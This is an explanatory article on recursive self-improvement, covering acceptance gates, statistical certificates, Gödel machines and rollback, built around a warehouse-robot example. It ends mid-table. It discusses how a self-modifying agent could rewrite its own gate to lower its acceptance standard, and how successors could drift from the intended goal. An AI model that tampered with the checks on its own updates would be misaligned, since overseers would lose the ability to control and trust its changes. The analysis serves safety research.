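# Recursive self-improvement: when an AI agent may safely rewrite its own learning algorithm

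## What it means for an agent to rewrite its own learning algorithm

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the procedure by which it improves. Most learning systems get better at a task using a learning procedure that stays as a programmer wrote it. A recursively self-improving system can change that procedure too, and it then uses the changed procedure for whatever it learns afterwards, so one bad change can spoil many later ones. Researchers disagree about what conditions must be met before a system adopts such a change. Some want a mathematical proof that the change is useful. Others would accept a track record combined with a way to undo the change, a statistical test, or limits that the designers set in advance. One line of work lets a reward signal inside the system determine when to change.

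The idea goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good (1962), who imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. His best-known statement of the argument, from 1965, is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Good was describing a feedback loop in technology at large, which need not involve any single program that rewrites itself (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, by contrast, is a design for a single program that may rewrite its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful. Today's coding agents fall somewhere between the two. OpenAI's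 *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher days, while people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### The agent, its goal and its learning algorithm

An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot that learns to move parcels. A utility function defines the robot's goal by assigning a number to each possible course of events. While the robot works, it receives rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it is doing. Rewards are extrinsic if they come from the task or the environment, and intrinsic if the agent computes them from its own state, for novelty or for progress in learning.

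The robot's behaviour depends on its parameters, the millions of numbers inside its neural network. Its learning algorithm is the procedure that turns experience into changes in behaviour, in this case by adjusting the parameters. After each batch of parcels the algorithm works out the direction *g* in which the robot's error would grow fastest, and takes a step the other way:

new parameters = old parameters − η × *g*

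The learning rate η sets the size of each step. With a large η the robot learns quickly but keeps overshooting good settings, while a small η lets it settle precisely but makes learning slow. Suppose the designers fixed η at 0.1. The robot now considers a different rule, which starts η at 0.1 and divides it by ten whenever the error has stopped falling for a thousand parcels.

In ordinary learning, only the parameters change. A rewrite, or self-modification, is a lasting change that an agent makes to itself. The rewrites that matter most here alter the learning algorithm. Replacing the constant η with the new rule is a rewrite. When the new rule later lowers η from 0.1 to 0.01, the robot is only following that rule, so the change is not a rewrite.

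The swap is recursive in the sense that the new rule shapes every later change to the parameters. If the same network also thinks up the robot's future rewrites, the rule shapes those as well. Some researchers want more than this before they use the word. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, write *h* for what the system does, *B* for everything that governs how it learns, and *U* for the procedure that revises *B*. One cycle then looks like this:

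*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*B*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *E*ₜ₊₁)

(*B*ₜ₊₁, *U*ₜ₊₁) = *U*ₜ(*B*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁, *F*ₜ₊₁)

Here *A* is the learning process, *E* is new experience and *F* is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. The robot's learning-rate rule belongs to *B*, and its method of searching for better rules is *U*. Pu and colleagues reserve "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also revise *U* and use the revised version in later cycles. By that standard, a robot that finds a better learning-rate rule through an unchanging search is only doing AutoML, the automated choice of learning methods and settings. It would qualify if it replaced the search, for example by testing several rules in parallel instead of adjusting one, and then relied on the new search.

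*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) adds the requirement that each updated improvement procedure be shown to produce a better-scoring system than the previous procedure does, given the same starting system, experience, and budget. According to Wen's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), existing systems have improved how they produce updates only in limited settings.

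The choice of definition matters less for safety than one might expect. A bad learning-rate rule does harm whether or not the search that found it can change. In the stricter case, where the search can change, the harm can also impair the search for a fix.

### From proposal to adoption

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, divide a self-improving system into a solver, which does the task, a proposer, which suggests changes, and a gate, which accepts or rejects them. The version now in use is the incumbent, and the proposed version is the candidate. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if the gate accepts it. The proposer then starts again from the current incumbent, so each decision affects which candidates come next. A successor is either the agent that exists after a rewrite or a new agent that the first one builds. Rollback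 means restoring an earlier version after a rewrite has gone through.

A certificate is the evidence a gate requires to support one stated claim about one candidate. The simplest gate accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on a set of test tasks. Across three benchmarks and two language models, Gao and colleagues found that on average 45.59% of the updates such a gate accepted were inferior. A candidate can score well on a small sample of tasks by luck, and a proposer that keeps getting feedback from the same tasks will start to produce candidates that suit those tasks in particular.

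A gate is sound if everything it accepts is good, and complete if it accepts everything that is good. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects every candidate is sound.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, ran the whole loop on a network that classifies images, varying the learning rate. They trained the network for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images, at a rate of 0.1. Then they made three copies and trained each for 20 more epochs, at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. The copy trained at 0.01 did best on a set of development images and became the candidate. The gate compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. Only the candidate was right in 3,941 draws, and only the incumbent was right in 954, so the gate accepted the candidate.

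The next three copies started from the newly adopted network, at 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001. The best gained 0.4 percentage points on the development images, which would have passed a gate that only requires a higher score. On the fresh draws it won 401 times and lost 405, so the incumbent stayed. The evidence for adopting the rejected network was missing, but the result does not show that it was worse.

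### Five things an agent can change

The learning rate is one of the smaller things an agent could rewrite. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) sorts everything a learning agent could rewrite into five "axes".

| Axis | What a rewrite changes | For the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The update rule, its schedule, when training stops | A new rule for setting η |
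| Representational | The range of functions the agent can express, including its encodings and retrieval memories | New features computed from the camera image |
| Architectural | How the parts connect and how information flows between them | A planning module between camera and arm |
| Substrate | The kind of machine and memory on which everything runs | A controller with much less memory |
| Metacognitive | The procedure that selects, orders and approves rewrites | A different test for new learning-rate rules |

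Wang and colleagues class a change to an agent's learning rate as algorithmic and a change to its network's width as representational or architectural, though a programmer might see both as routine tuning. A new learning rate changes how the agent moves through the functions it can already express, whereas a wider network lets it express new ones. This difference is important in their theory because guaranteed learnability depends on a bound on the range of functions the agent can reach. Algorithmic rewrites carry a separate risk. An agent that keeps picking whichever update rule looks best on recent, limited evidence can overfit its choice of rule and do worse in the long run, even though each rule is sound by itself.

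The metacognitive axis poses a particular problem because it includes the gate itself. If the robot may rewrite its gate, the easiest way to get the next learning-rate rule accepted is to lower the standard. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gate must stay fixed, be enforced by an outside party, or change only in ways that preserve the limits it imposes on everything else. The last option starts a regress, which they do not claim to have solved. Wu and colleagues take a simpler approach. They put the evaluator, access to the test data and the record of past tests in a protected layer that the agent may not rewrite, and they add that a certificate issued under the old gate does not authorise a change of gate.

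How much an agent can improve itself under such a restriction depends partly on how self-improvement is defined. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) includes the verifiers that accept updates among the things a recursive update can change. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that an agent's improvement program can be editable even if its acceptance rules are not. Under the second view, an agent could be recursive in the strict sense of Pu and colleagues and still be unable to change its acceptance rules.

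### What a certificate can be about

In the image experiment, the gate certified only that one frozen network classified a particular pool of images better than another, not that 0.01 is a good learning rate to switch to in future training. Wu and colleagues are careful to make this distinction. To certify a training procedure, a gate has to compare scores from fresh runs of the old and new procedures, with the randomness of training redrawn for each run. The result then applies to the average over runs, and any single network trained with the better procedure may still be poor.

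If a robot trained under the new learning-rate rule outperforms the current one, that is evidence about that particular robot. To install the rule permanently, the agent needs evidence about how well the rule trains robots in general. This usually takes far more work to gather, because each observation requires a whole training run, whereas testing a single robot requires only a parcel per observation.

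A third claim is that the successor still pursues the goal its designers intended. Higher scores do not establish this, whether they come from one frozen model or an average over runs. Suppose the designers want parcels to arrive quickly and in one piece, but the gate measures only parcels per hour. The robot handles a parcel every minute and breaks one only every few weeks. The new rule lowers η each time the error levels off, so by the time the robot has broken enough parcels to learn from, its learning steps may be too small to change its grip. It would then be faster than the incumbent but rougher with the parcels, and it would pass both of the other tests without gaming them.

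*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) calls a shift of this kind "intent drift" when it builds up over successive updates. One example is a research agent that comes to favour publishable findings over independent replication. Gong, Bi and colleagues caution that existing studies of misaligned models do not by themselves show drift across updates, so intent drift is better supported as a possibility than as an observed pattern.

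Wang and colleagues distinguish the loss, which measures errors on the task, from the utility the agent uses to decide whether to modify itself. The utility may also include running costs or other constraints, so a rewrite can raise it without reducing errors. A rewrite can also improve both without doing what the designers intended, and a larger sample of parcels per hour would not correct either mismatch.

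### Risk per rewrite and risk over a lifetime

A gate that relies on samples will sometimes make mistakes. A false acceptance occurs when the agent adopts a candidate that lacks the property the gate is meant to ensure. If that property is improvement, adopting a useless learning-rate rule is a false acceptance, just like adopting a harmful one.

Suppose the gate has a 5% chance of passing a candidate that is no improvement. That may be tolerable for a single rewrite, but the agent keeps submitting candidates. If it submits 40 that are no improvement and the gate's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, and the expected number of false acceptances is two.

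Under a lifetime limit, the designers instead fix a risk budget, the total probability of false acceptance that they will allow over the agent's whole life, and each test uses part of it. With a budget of 5% and 40 planned tests, each test could run at 0.125%. The probability of at least one error can never exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so the total risk stays within 5% even when the errors are not independent. If nobody knows how many tests there will be, the *k*-th test can run at 5% divided by *k*(*k* + 1), which gives 2.5% for the first test, about 0.83% for the second and about 0.42% for the third. These levels never add up to more than 5%. Wu and colleagues used the first two for their two decisions about the image network. They count risk over the agent's whole life because an agent can often roll back to an old version but may not recover the resources it has used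 or the opportunities it would have met on another path.

The 87% figure assumes a bad case, in which no candidate is any good and the gate errs as often as its limit permits. Wu and colleagues also simulated 40-round lives with a mixture of good, useless and harmful candidates. A limit of 5% per test led to at least one false acceptance in only 3.35% to 3.95% of lives, and a lifetime budget of 5% reduced that to between 0.15% and 0.20%. Almost all of the difference came from useless rewrites, not harmful ones. The lifetime budget also rejected more good candidates, and the agents under it ended with lower utility in every setting. The per-test limit therefore did better on balance in these simulations, but there is no guarantee that it would do so elsewhere.

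As a compromise, Gao and colleagues propose limiting the expected share of bad rewrites among those the gate accepts. A 5% limit would allow an agent that had adopted 40 rewrites to have adopted two bad ones on average. That seems reasonable for a score that later rewrites can recover. It is harder to accept for the claim about the goal, because one successor with the wrong goal might be enough to do the harm.

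## Rewriting only after a proof: the Gödel machine

Under the strictest kind of gate, an agent keeps its current code until it has a mathematical proof that a rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber (2003) designed such an agent in *Gödel Machines*. The agent reasons about its own code, including the code that does the reasoning, so he named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician whose 1931 theorems depend on formulas that refer to themselves. The agent may rewrite any part of its software, even the gate, if it first proves that the rewrite is useful.

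### A solver and a proof searcher

The initial software has two parts, a problem solver and a proof searcher, which share the machine's time. The problem solver deals with the environment and can be any existing learning method, such as the warehouse robot's network with its constant learning rate of 0.1. The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the software and a proof that running this program now is useful.

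"Useful" has an exact meaning here. The machine's life consists of time steps up to *T*, each step τ brings a reward *r*(τ), and the utility of a situation is the total reward the machine can expect from then on:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[ *r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

In this formula, *s* is the machine's internal state, including its memory, and *Env* is the state of the environment. The designers may choose another formal goal, such as the worst case instead of the average. A long proof search lowers utility if it delays parcels.

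Every proof starts from axioms that the designers put into the initial software.

| Axioms | What they describe | For the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's state | Arithmetic on the robot's processor, rounding included |
| Reward | Which inputs count as reward, and what computing and acting cost | Points for a delivery, a penalty for a breakage |
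| Environment | How the world may respond, if only as a set of possible probability distributions | The mix of parcels and how easily they break |
| Uncertainty | The standard rules of arithmetic, probability and statistics | Bounds on the average over many parcels |
| Initial state | The starting software itself | The network, its learning rule and the proof searcher |
| Utility | The quantity to maximise | Expected total reward until the robot retires |

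The initial-state axioms require the software to contain a description of itself, which looks circular. Schmidhuber points out that this is possible in principle, because some programs can print their own code.

The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, which can extend a proof only through a fixed set of instructions. One instruction adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems. No instruction can add an invalid step, so the gate only has to check whether the last line of the proof has the right form. Another instruction turns the current contents of part of the memory into a theorem, which lets proofs draw on experience. If the robot has logged its last thousand errors, for example, a proof can use that log as a premise.

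### What the machine has to prove

The last line must be a target theorem, an inequality of this form:

*u*(state at *t*₁ with switchbit = 1) > *u*(state at *t*₁ with switchbit = 0)

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. If it is set to 1, the rewriting program takes over at time *t*₁, and if it stays at 0, the present software keeps running and searching for proofs. The right-hand side therefore includes the value of any later rewrites the present software may make, which makes it much more than the value of that software left unchanged.

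Suppose the robot can expect a reward of 100 if it never changes, and a candidate learning rule would raise this to 105. If the robot kept its current rule and let the searcher run, the searcher would find a rule worth 120 in an hour. The delay would reduce the reward by 2, so continuing would yield 118. A rewrite that installs the candidate rule but deletes the searcher fails the test, because it fixes the reward at 105. The same rule can pass if the rewrite leaves the searcher running. The robot would still find the better rule, and the delay might reduce the reward by only 1 because the interim rule is better than the old one, so switching would yield 119.

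Once the searcher has proved a target theorem, a checking routine confirms that enough time remains before *t*₁, because the theorem is about a switch at that moment. The routine then sets the bit, waits until *t*₁, and hands control to the rewriting program. That program may overwrite everything except what only the hardware can change, such as the clock and the incoming data. The design requires no trial period, and the old version is kept only if the rewriting program saves it.

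The machine can also rewrite its proof searcher. Suppose the searcher finds a way to run one of its own subroutines twice as fast with the same results. According to Schmidhuber, it may be easy to prove that the speed-up is worth the negligible time it takes to install, whatever the exact utilities are, so the searcher need not calculate the robot's expected reward with and without the change. The faster searcher then takes over and may improve itself again. Schmidhuber expects most rewrites of the searcher to be limited in this way, but the machine may also delete the searcher to save time if the best policy in its environment is to press one lever as fast as possible forever.

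### The optimality theorem and what it rests on

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any utility function the designers can formalise, assuming the axioms are consistent. Whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different rewrite later.

In the proof, the machine has only two options, to switch now or to continue searching, and the second already includes every alternative that the searcher would find later. If one of those alternatives made waiting the better choice, the target theorem would be false, and the machine should not have been able to prove it. So, unlike a greedy search, the machine does not get stuck by accepting a small gain that rules out a larger one. The argument also covers the effect of changing the learning algorithm on later rewrites, because the utility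 on each side of the inequality already includes their consequences.

A rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to the alternatives that the machine's own searcher would find, with its current axioms and in the time left. The comparison omits any better learning rule that the searcher would never reach, so a machine with a weak searcher can make optimal rewrites that a stronger machine would reject. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine may adopt any rewrite that provably does no harm. If the gate is meant to ensure improvement, those that bring no improvement would count as false acceptances.

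The safety of a rewrite depends mostly on the axioms. If they contradict each other, every statement follows from them, including a target theorem for any program, so the proof requirement no longer rules out any rewrite. Even consistent axioms can be false about the warehouse, so a rewrite proved from them may still be bad in practice. The machine also takes its initial utility function as given. If that function rewards only parcels per hour, the machine may correctly prove that a faster and rougher robot is better. It can replace the function only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one.

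### The learning-rate rule as a theorem

Take the robot's proposed learning-rate rule, which starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold whenever the error levels off. To adopt it, a Gödel machine would have to establish:

1. how the processor carries out the old and new updates on millions of parameters;
2. what parcels the robot may meet for the rest of its life, and with what probabilities;
3. how the parameters would develop under each rule;
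4. how those parameters affect the robot's grip, and so its speed, its breakages and its reward;
5. what each version of the robot would later rewrite, and that the total still favours switching now.

The fifth item includes proofs about what a future proof searcher will do. Löb's theorem may be an obstacle to these proofs because it limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable.

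In a small enough world the third item is easy. Let the robot have a single parameter *w* and an error of *w*²/2, so that the best setting is 0 and the true slope at *w* is *w* itself. Each measured slope contains random noise with variance 1. The update is then

new *w* = (1 − η)*w* − η × noise

and the mean squared distance from the best setting, *V*, settles where *V* = (1 − η)²*V* + η². The solution is *V* = η/(2 − η), about 0.053 for a rate of 0.1 and 0.005 for a rate of 0.01. Lowering the rate removes nine-tenths of the remaining error, and the proof takes two lines.

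If the best setting instead drifts as the mix of parcels changes, taking an independent random step of typical size 0.1 with each parcel, the formula becomes *V* = (η² + 0.01)/(η(2 − η)). This gives about 0.11 at the old rate and 0.51 at the new one. The same rewrite now makes the mean squared distance from the best setting nearly five times larger, because the robot adapts too slowly. A machine with an axiom that the best setting never moves would still have adopted the rewrite, because its proof would follow correctly from that false axiom.

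Real networks have no such formula. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) attempted something far more modest than the third item. It proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that had already been trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Across the 102 proof strategies it tried, shorter proofs seemed to require an understanding of how the network did the task. Small errors with no structure to exploit also added up, which made compact proofs hard to find. For the learning-rate rule, the machine would need to prove results about a much larger network while that network is still changing.

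Randomness alone does not make the proof impossible. In the toy world, an axiom gave the size of the noise, so the noise did not prevent a proof. Wu and colleagues also see no conflict between formal reasoning and chance, and say the practical difficulty is obtaining the model and the proof for a complex learner.

The design lets the robot try to get around items 3 and 4 by experiment. It could train a copy under the new rule, enter the results as observed theorems, and prove that the expected reward is higher given those results. But the proof then depends on an axiom about how well a short trial predicts the rest of the robot's life, and if the designers guessed at that axiom, the proof rests on their guess. Statistical gates establish a weaker claim, about a stated test, with a small chance of error.

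### The case for waiting

The design is most attractive for an agent that will rewrite itself many times. A valid proof from true axioms has no chance of error that could accumulate, so the fortieth rewrite is as safe as the first and the agent needs no risk budget. Repeated attempts by the proposer add no risk either, because no number of attempts will make a false statement provable from those axioms.

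Evidence from program optimisation suggests that this advantage is worth having. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of small graphics-processor programs that an automated optimiser had accepted as faster replacements. The audit found correctness failures in 39.5% of them. Requiring a proof that the old and new programs agree on every input would have prevented those failures.

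Statistical mistakes tend to be scattered, but with proofs, one false axiom about the warehouse can lead the agent to accept a whole series of bad rewrites. A designer who trusts the axioms should still prefer proof, but it provides no error rate to include in an error budget if the axioms are in doubt.

### Objections and Schmidhuber's replies

Uncertainty about the world does not rule out formal proof. Schmidhuber argues that the Gödel machine can use the ordinary axioms of probability, and that the machine-learning literature already contains many proofs by humans about random environments. But those proofs usually assume something like a fixed distribution of data, and the Gödel machine needs assumptions that hold for its actual surroundings over its whole lifetime.

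The search for a proof can also be very slow. The initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their prior probability, and a technique of ten instructions, drawn from a set of 16, has a probability of 1 in 16¹⁰. If that technique took one second to run on its own, the searcher could take on the order of 35,000 years to complete it. Schmidhuber calls this search optimal up to a constant factor, and here the constant is about a trillion. He replies that a Gödel machine, unlike earlier designs with fixed provers, can rewrite its searcher and shrink the constant. But it has to use the slow searcher to find the first proof that justifies such a rewrite. He treats this as the main practical question left open, and suggests giving the machine useful theorems as extra axioms so that it doesn't have to derive them.

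Some rewrites would improve the machine, but no proof of this exists. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. He adds that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine meets a limited number of events. He also says that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either".

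That last reply holds for people doing mathematics but not for people doing engineering. Engineers adopt learning-rate schedules because they work in trials, usually without a proof that they will work on the next task, and many of those decisions turn out well. In the terms of the previous section, the gate is sound if its axioms are true, but it is very incomplete. A Gödel machine that never finds a proof keeps running its initial solver and spends computation on a search that yields nothing.

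Schmidhuber also answers two worries about safety. The first is that a harmless rewrite might allow a destructive one later. The target theorem covers this because the utility of the first rewrite includes everything that follows from it. The second is that the machine might install a bogus utility function with huge rewards. It cannot do so without a proof that the change is good by its present utility function. Both answers are correct within the formal system, but they depend on how well that system describes the machine and its environment.

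### What people have built

Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. An early overview, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, reports that no practical implementation existed and that one would probably need a careful choice of axioms and searcher. *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) later addressed how to build one.

Two years later, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink about the work's progress in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Steunebrink had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code has about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect and modify itself on an ordinary desktop. He was still working on how to describe the system's behaviour inside a program that the system runs. It was also unclear how well automated theorem provers would handle live code that contains the prover. Steunebrink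 was not optimistic that one could program a Gödel machine and then just wait. As a hedge, he had a second project in which people would guide a system's growth through tests and corrections.

Later systems have kept parts of the idea. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark results instead of proofs, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) presents an agent that proves theorems and rewrites its own tools and workflow. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verifies each theorem the agent proves. But those proofs are about mathematics, and the agent's progress is still measured by its score on a set of problems.

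### Cheaper proofs, same axioms

When Schmidhuber wrote, proving properties of real software took enormous effort. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Adding one feature took about a person-year of re-verification. For an agent that rewrites itself often, the re-verification effort is more discouraging than the size of the original proof.

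AI has changed how proofs are found and maintained. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. After a change to the kernel's code, the agents typically repaired the proofs in 35 minutes, but the longest repair took 12.2 hours.

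AI has made proofs much less work to find and repair, but they are still very long. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof, or 190 for every line of kernel code, compared with 19 for seL4. The two projects are not directly comparable, since the xv6 proof goes down to the behaviour of the processor and also covers several user programs. Finding the proofs took 102 days, while checking them all takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

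Finding proofs can also be difficult and expensive. On *SeVerus* (2026), a benchmark for verifying programs in the language Rust, two of the three agents rebuilt the whole proof for each small project. On one larger project, one of them proved 47 of the 153 supporting lemmas and the other proved 42. On another, with 655 lemmas, they succeeded only when they were given almost the entire proof. Prices also vary widely. *VERITAS* (2026) reports two to three cents for each additional theorem its method proved. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) uses another system's average of $12.60 per problem to estimate that the proof goals of seL4 would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million.

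The closest working approximation of a proved rewrite comes from Ye and colleagues. Their agents replace a function with a faster one and prove in Lean that both return the same result on every valid input. They succeeded for 156 of 189 functions. One rewrite ran more than 4,000 times faster because it stored intermediate results that the original kept recomputing. The proof shows only that the results are the same, so the researchers timed the code to measure the speedup. In 17 complete applications, the proved rewrites sped up 47 of 51 test scenarios. A method like this could justify a faster implementation of the robot's existing learning rule, but not a new learning rate, because a new rate is meant to produce different parameters.

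To go further, someone has to formally specify what "better" means and how the world behaves. When *SWE-Proof* (2026) gave agents a formal specification for a software repair, also asking for a proof changed their token use by less than 6%. But as Donaldson warns, a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification.

Even hardware axioms, the easiest kind, need testing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from the official formal model of their processor and found a bug in it. When they tested their model of the whole computer against three reference implementations, they found 35 discrepancies. For instance, their simulated disk handled requests in order, but a real disk controller may reorder them. For the robot, the designers would need equally good axioms about parcels, floors and customers. They could check those only by observing a sample of warehouse events, which would bring back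 the sampling error that the proof was supposed to remove.

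## Rewriting on trial and undoing what fails: the success-story algorithm and rollback

An agent that cannot prove a rewrite useful could adopt it anyway, watch the results, and restore the old version if they are poor. Schmidhuber worked on a method of this kind years before he designed the Gödel machine. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) lets the agent make any change and decide afterwards which changes to keep. Schmidhuber later judged proof search much more powerful in theory, but the older method runs on ordinary computers, and he and his colleagues tested it on several tasks.

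### A stack of saved changes

In *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph (1997) call a learner's modifiable components its policy. If the learning algorithm is one of those components, the policy is self-modifying. The warehouse robot's policy would include its network and the rule that sets its learning rate η. Learning is then an action the robot can choose, and it takes time, as lifting a parcel does.

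Just before each change, the success-story algorithm copies the components about to change onto a stack, which returns the most recently added item first. It stops periodically at checkpoints to evaluate the changes made so far. At the end of each checkpoint, it adds a marker to the stack with the current time and the total reward so far. The algorithm keeps or undoes all the changes made between two checkpoints together, so the example below treats each group as one change.

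Write *R*(*t*) for the total reward up to the present time *t*, and *t*₁ to *t*ₖ for the times on the markers still in the stack. After a checkpoint, the surviving changes satisfy

*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁))/(*t* − *t*₁) < … < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*ₖ))/(*t* − *t*ₖ)

The robot must have earned more reward per unit of time since each surviving change than since the one before it. Suppose the robot reaches a checkpoint at time 100 with a total reward of 50. It made change 1 at time 40, when its total was 10, and change 2 at time 80, when its total was 38.

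| Measured from | Reward since then | Time since then | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Change 1 | 40 | 60 | 0.667 |
| Change 2 | 12 | 20 | 0.6 |

The algorithm starts with the latest change. Since 0.6 is less than 0.667, it undoes change 2 by taking the saved components off the stack and restoring them. It then compares change 1 with the start. Since 0.667 is more than 0.5, change 1 stays, and the algorithm adds a new marker for time 100.

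The algorithm had to undo change 2 even though the robot earned more under it than its lifetime average, because change 2 had to beat the higher rate earned since change 1. The decision was close. With three more units of reward since time 80, the rate since change 2 would have been 0.75 and the rate since change 1 would have been 0.717, so change 2 would have stayed. The criterion makes no allowance for luck, so it provides no error rate of the kind a statistical gate can provide. But a change that survives is kept only provisionally, because the algorithm recalculates the rates at every later checkpoint.

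Rollback never resets the clock or the reward total. The robot earned 0.7 per unit of time between times 40 and 80, so change 2 probably reduced its total reward by about two units. That poor stretch now counts against change 1.

### Credit for later changes

A change to a learning algorithm often helps only through what the agent learns next. The success-story algorithm can detect this benefit because the reward rate since a change includes all the reward from later changes. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* says that a change's success "recursively depends on the success of later modifications" that it helps make possible.

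Suppose that change 1 doesn't make the robot any faster, but makes it spend more time trying out learning rates. Between times 40 and 60 these trials slow it down, and it collects only 4 units of reward. At time 60 it finds a better learning rate and collects another 36 units by time 100. If the next checkpoint comes at time 100, the reward rate since time 40 is again 0.667 against a lifetime rate of 0.5, so the algorithm keeps both changes. A test of the robot's speed just before and just after change 1 would have rejected the change.

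A checkpoint at time 60 would also have rejected the change, because the reward rate since the change was then 0.2, below the lifetime rate of 0.233. Schmidhuber and his colleagues found no generally good way to time checkpoints, because nobody knows in advance how long rewards will take to arrive. They let the policy influence the timing so that the agent could learn when to call for an evaluation.

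The same arithmetic can credit a change that did nothing. If the parcels had just become lighter at time 60, the numbers would be identical. The robot has only one life, so there is no run without the change to compare it with. Schmidhuber and colleagues explicitly assume that changes that have survived every checkpoint so far will remain useful. They also concede that the method makes little sense where reward keeps falling whatever the agent does. In that case, the algorithm would undo even a change that had slowed the fall.

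### The original experiments

The best evidence that undoing helps comes from an experiment in a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven goals, each farther from the start than the last. The learner had to find programs that steered an agent to the goals. It used Levin search, which divides running time among programs according to their probability. An adaptive version also raised the probability of the instructions in each successful program, which changed its later searches. The learner had to find four goals in the first stage and one more in each of three later stages, with ten rounds per stage.

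Plain Levin search needed 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals. The adaptive version needed 289,000 the first time it faced all seven, and 230,000 when the researchers added the success-story algorithm, so most of the saving came from adapting the search. Undoing failed changes made a larger difference over the whole run, cutting the total from 1.82 million steps to 873,000.

Those figures are for each version's best learning rate, chosen from 0.01 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01. With undoing, the learner solved all the tasks at every rate. Without undoing, a learner that carried its changes over from stage to stage worked only at small rates.

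One episode shows how undoing changes helped. After the learner found goal 5, its probabilities favoured the simplest program for that goal so strongly that goal 6 became hard to find. As steps passed without a reward, the reward rate since the recent changes fell, and the algorithm undid them. Jump instructions became more likely again, and the learner found goal 6 sooner. At the end of the run, it had 63 changes in force, compared with 996 without undoing. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* later described earlier ways of adapting Levin search as heuristic and prone to overfitting, a problem that undoing limited here.

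Carrying over the surviving changes helped the learner find new goals faster, but it then needed more steps in the last round of each stage. Those rounds took 9,920 steps in total, against 6,230 for a learner that wiped its probabilities at the start of every stage. The researchers attributed the extra steps to remnants of old solutions.

Another experiment also let the learner change its method of adapting the search, which had been fixed in the maze. The learner had a few arithmetic instructions, plus one that raised the probability of any chosen instruction, including itself, by 15%. The tasks were five functions of increasing difficulty, from *x* + *y* to (*x* + *y* − *z*)⁸. After about 100 million trials the learner computed the last function almost perfectly, whereas random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. It modified itself some 500,000 times, and about 200 of the changes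 were still in force at the end. It made self-modification more frequent early on and rarer once there was little left to learn.

This is a real case of a program changing how it changes itself, but the comparison with random search favors the learner. Random search had to find the hardest function from scratch, while the learner could build on easier ones. The researchers did not report a run without rollback, so nobody can tell how much the success-story algorithm contributed.

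In a third task, two such learners shared a simulated world where they had to fetch keys and open doors for each other. At first they reached the goal once in 300,000 cycles. After 130,000 trials, the average trial across four simulations was 60 times shorter. Several variants of Q-learning, a standard way of learning from rewards, never solved the task.

### What a rollback has to restore

These learners were easy to restore because their policies were tables of probabilities. A modern agent keeps its state in many places, and a rollback that misses one of them may leave a mix of old and new state that nobody has tested.

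| Part | What happens if the rollback leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Parameters | The robot keeps the grip it learned under the failed rule |
| Optimiser state, such as the current η and running averages of past slopes | The old network takes learning steps meant for the new one |
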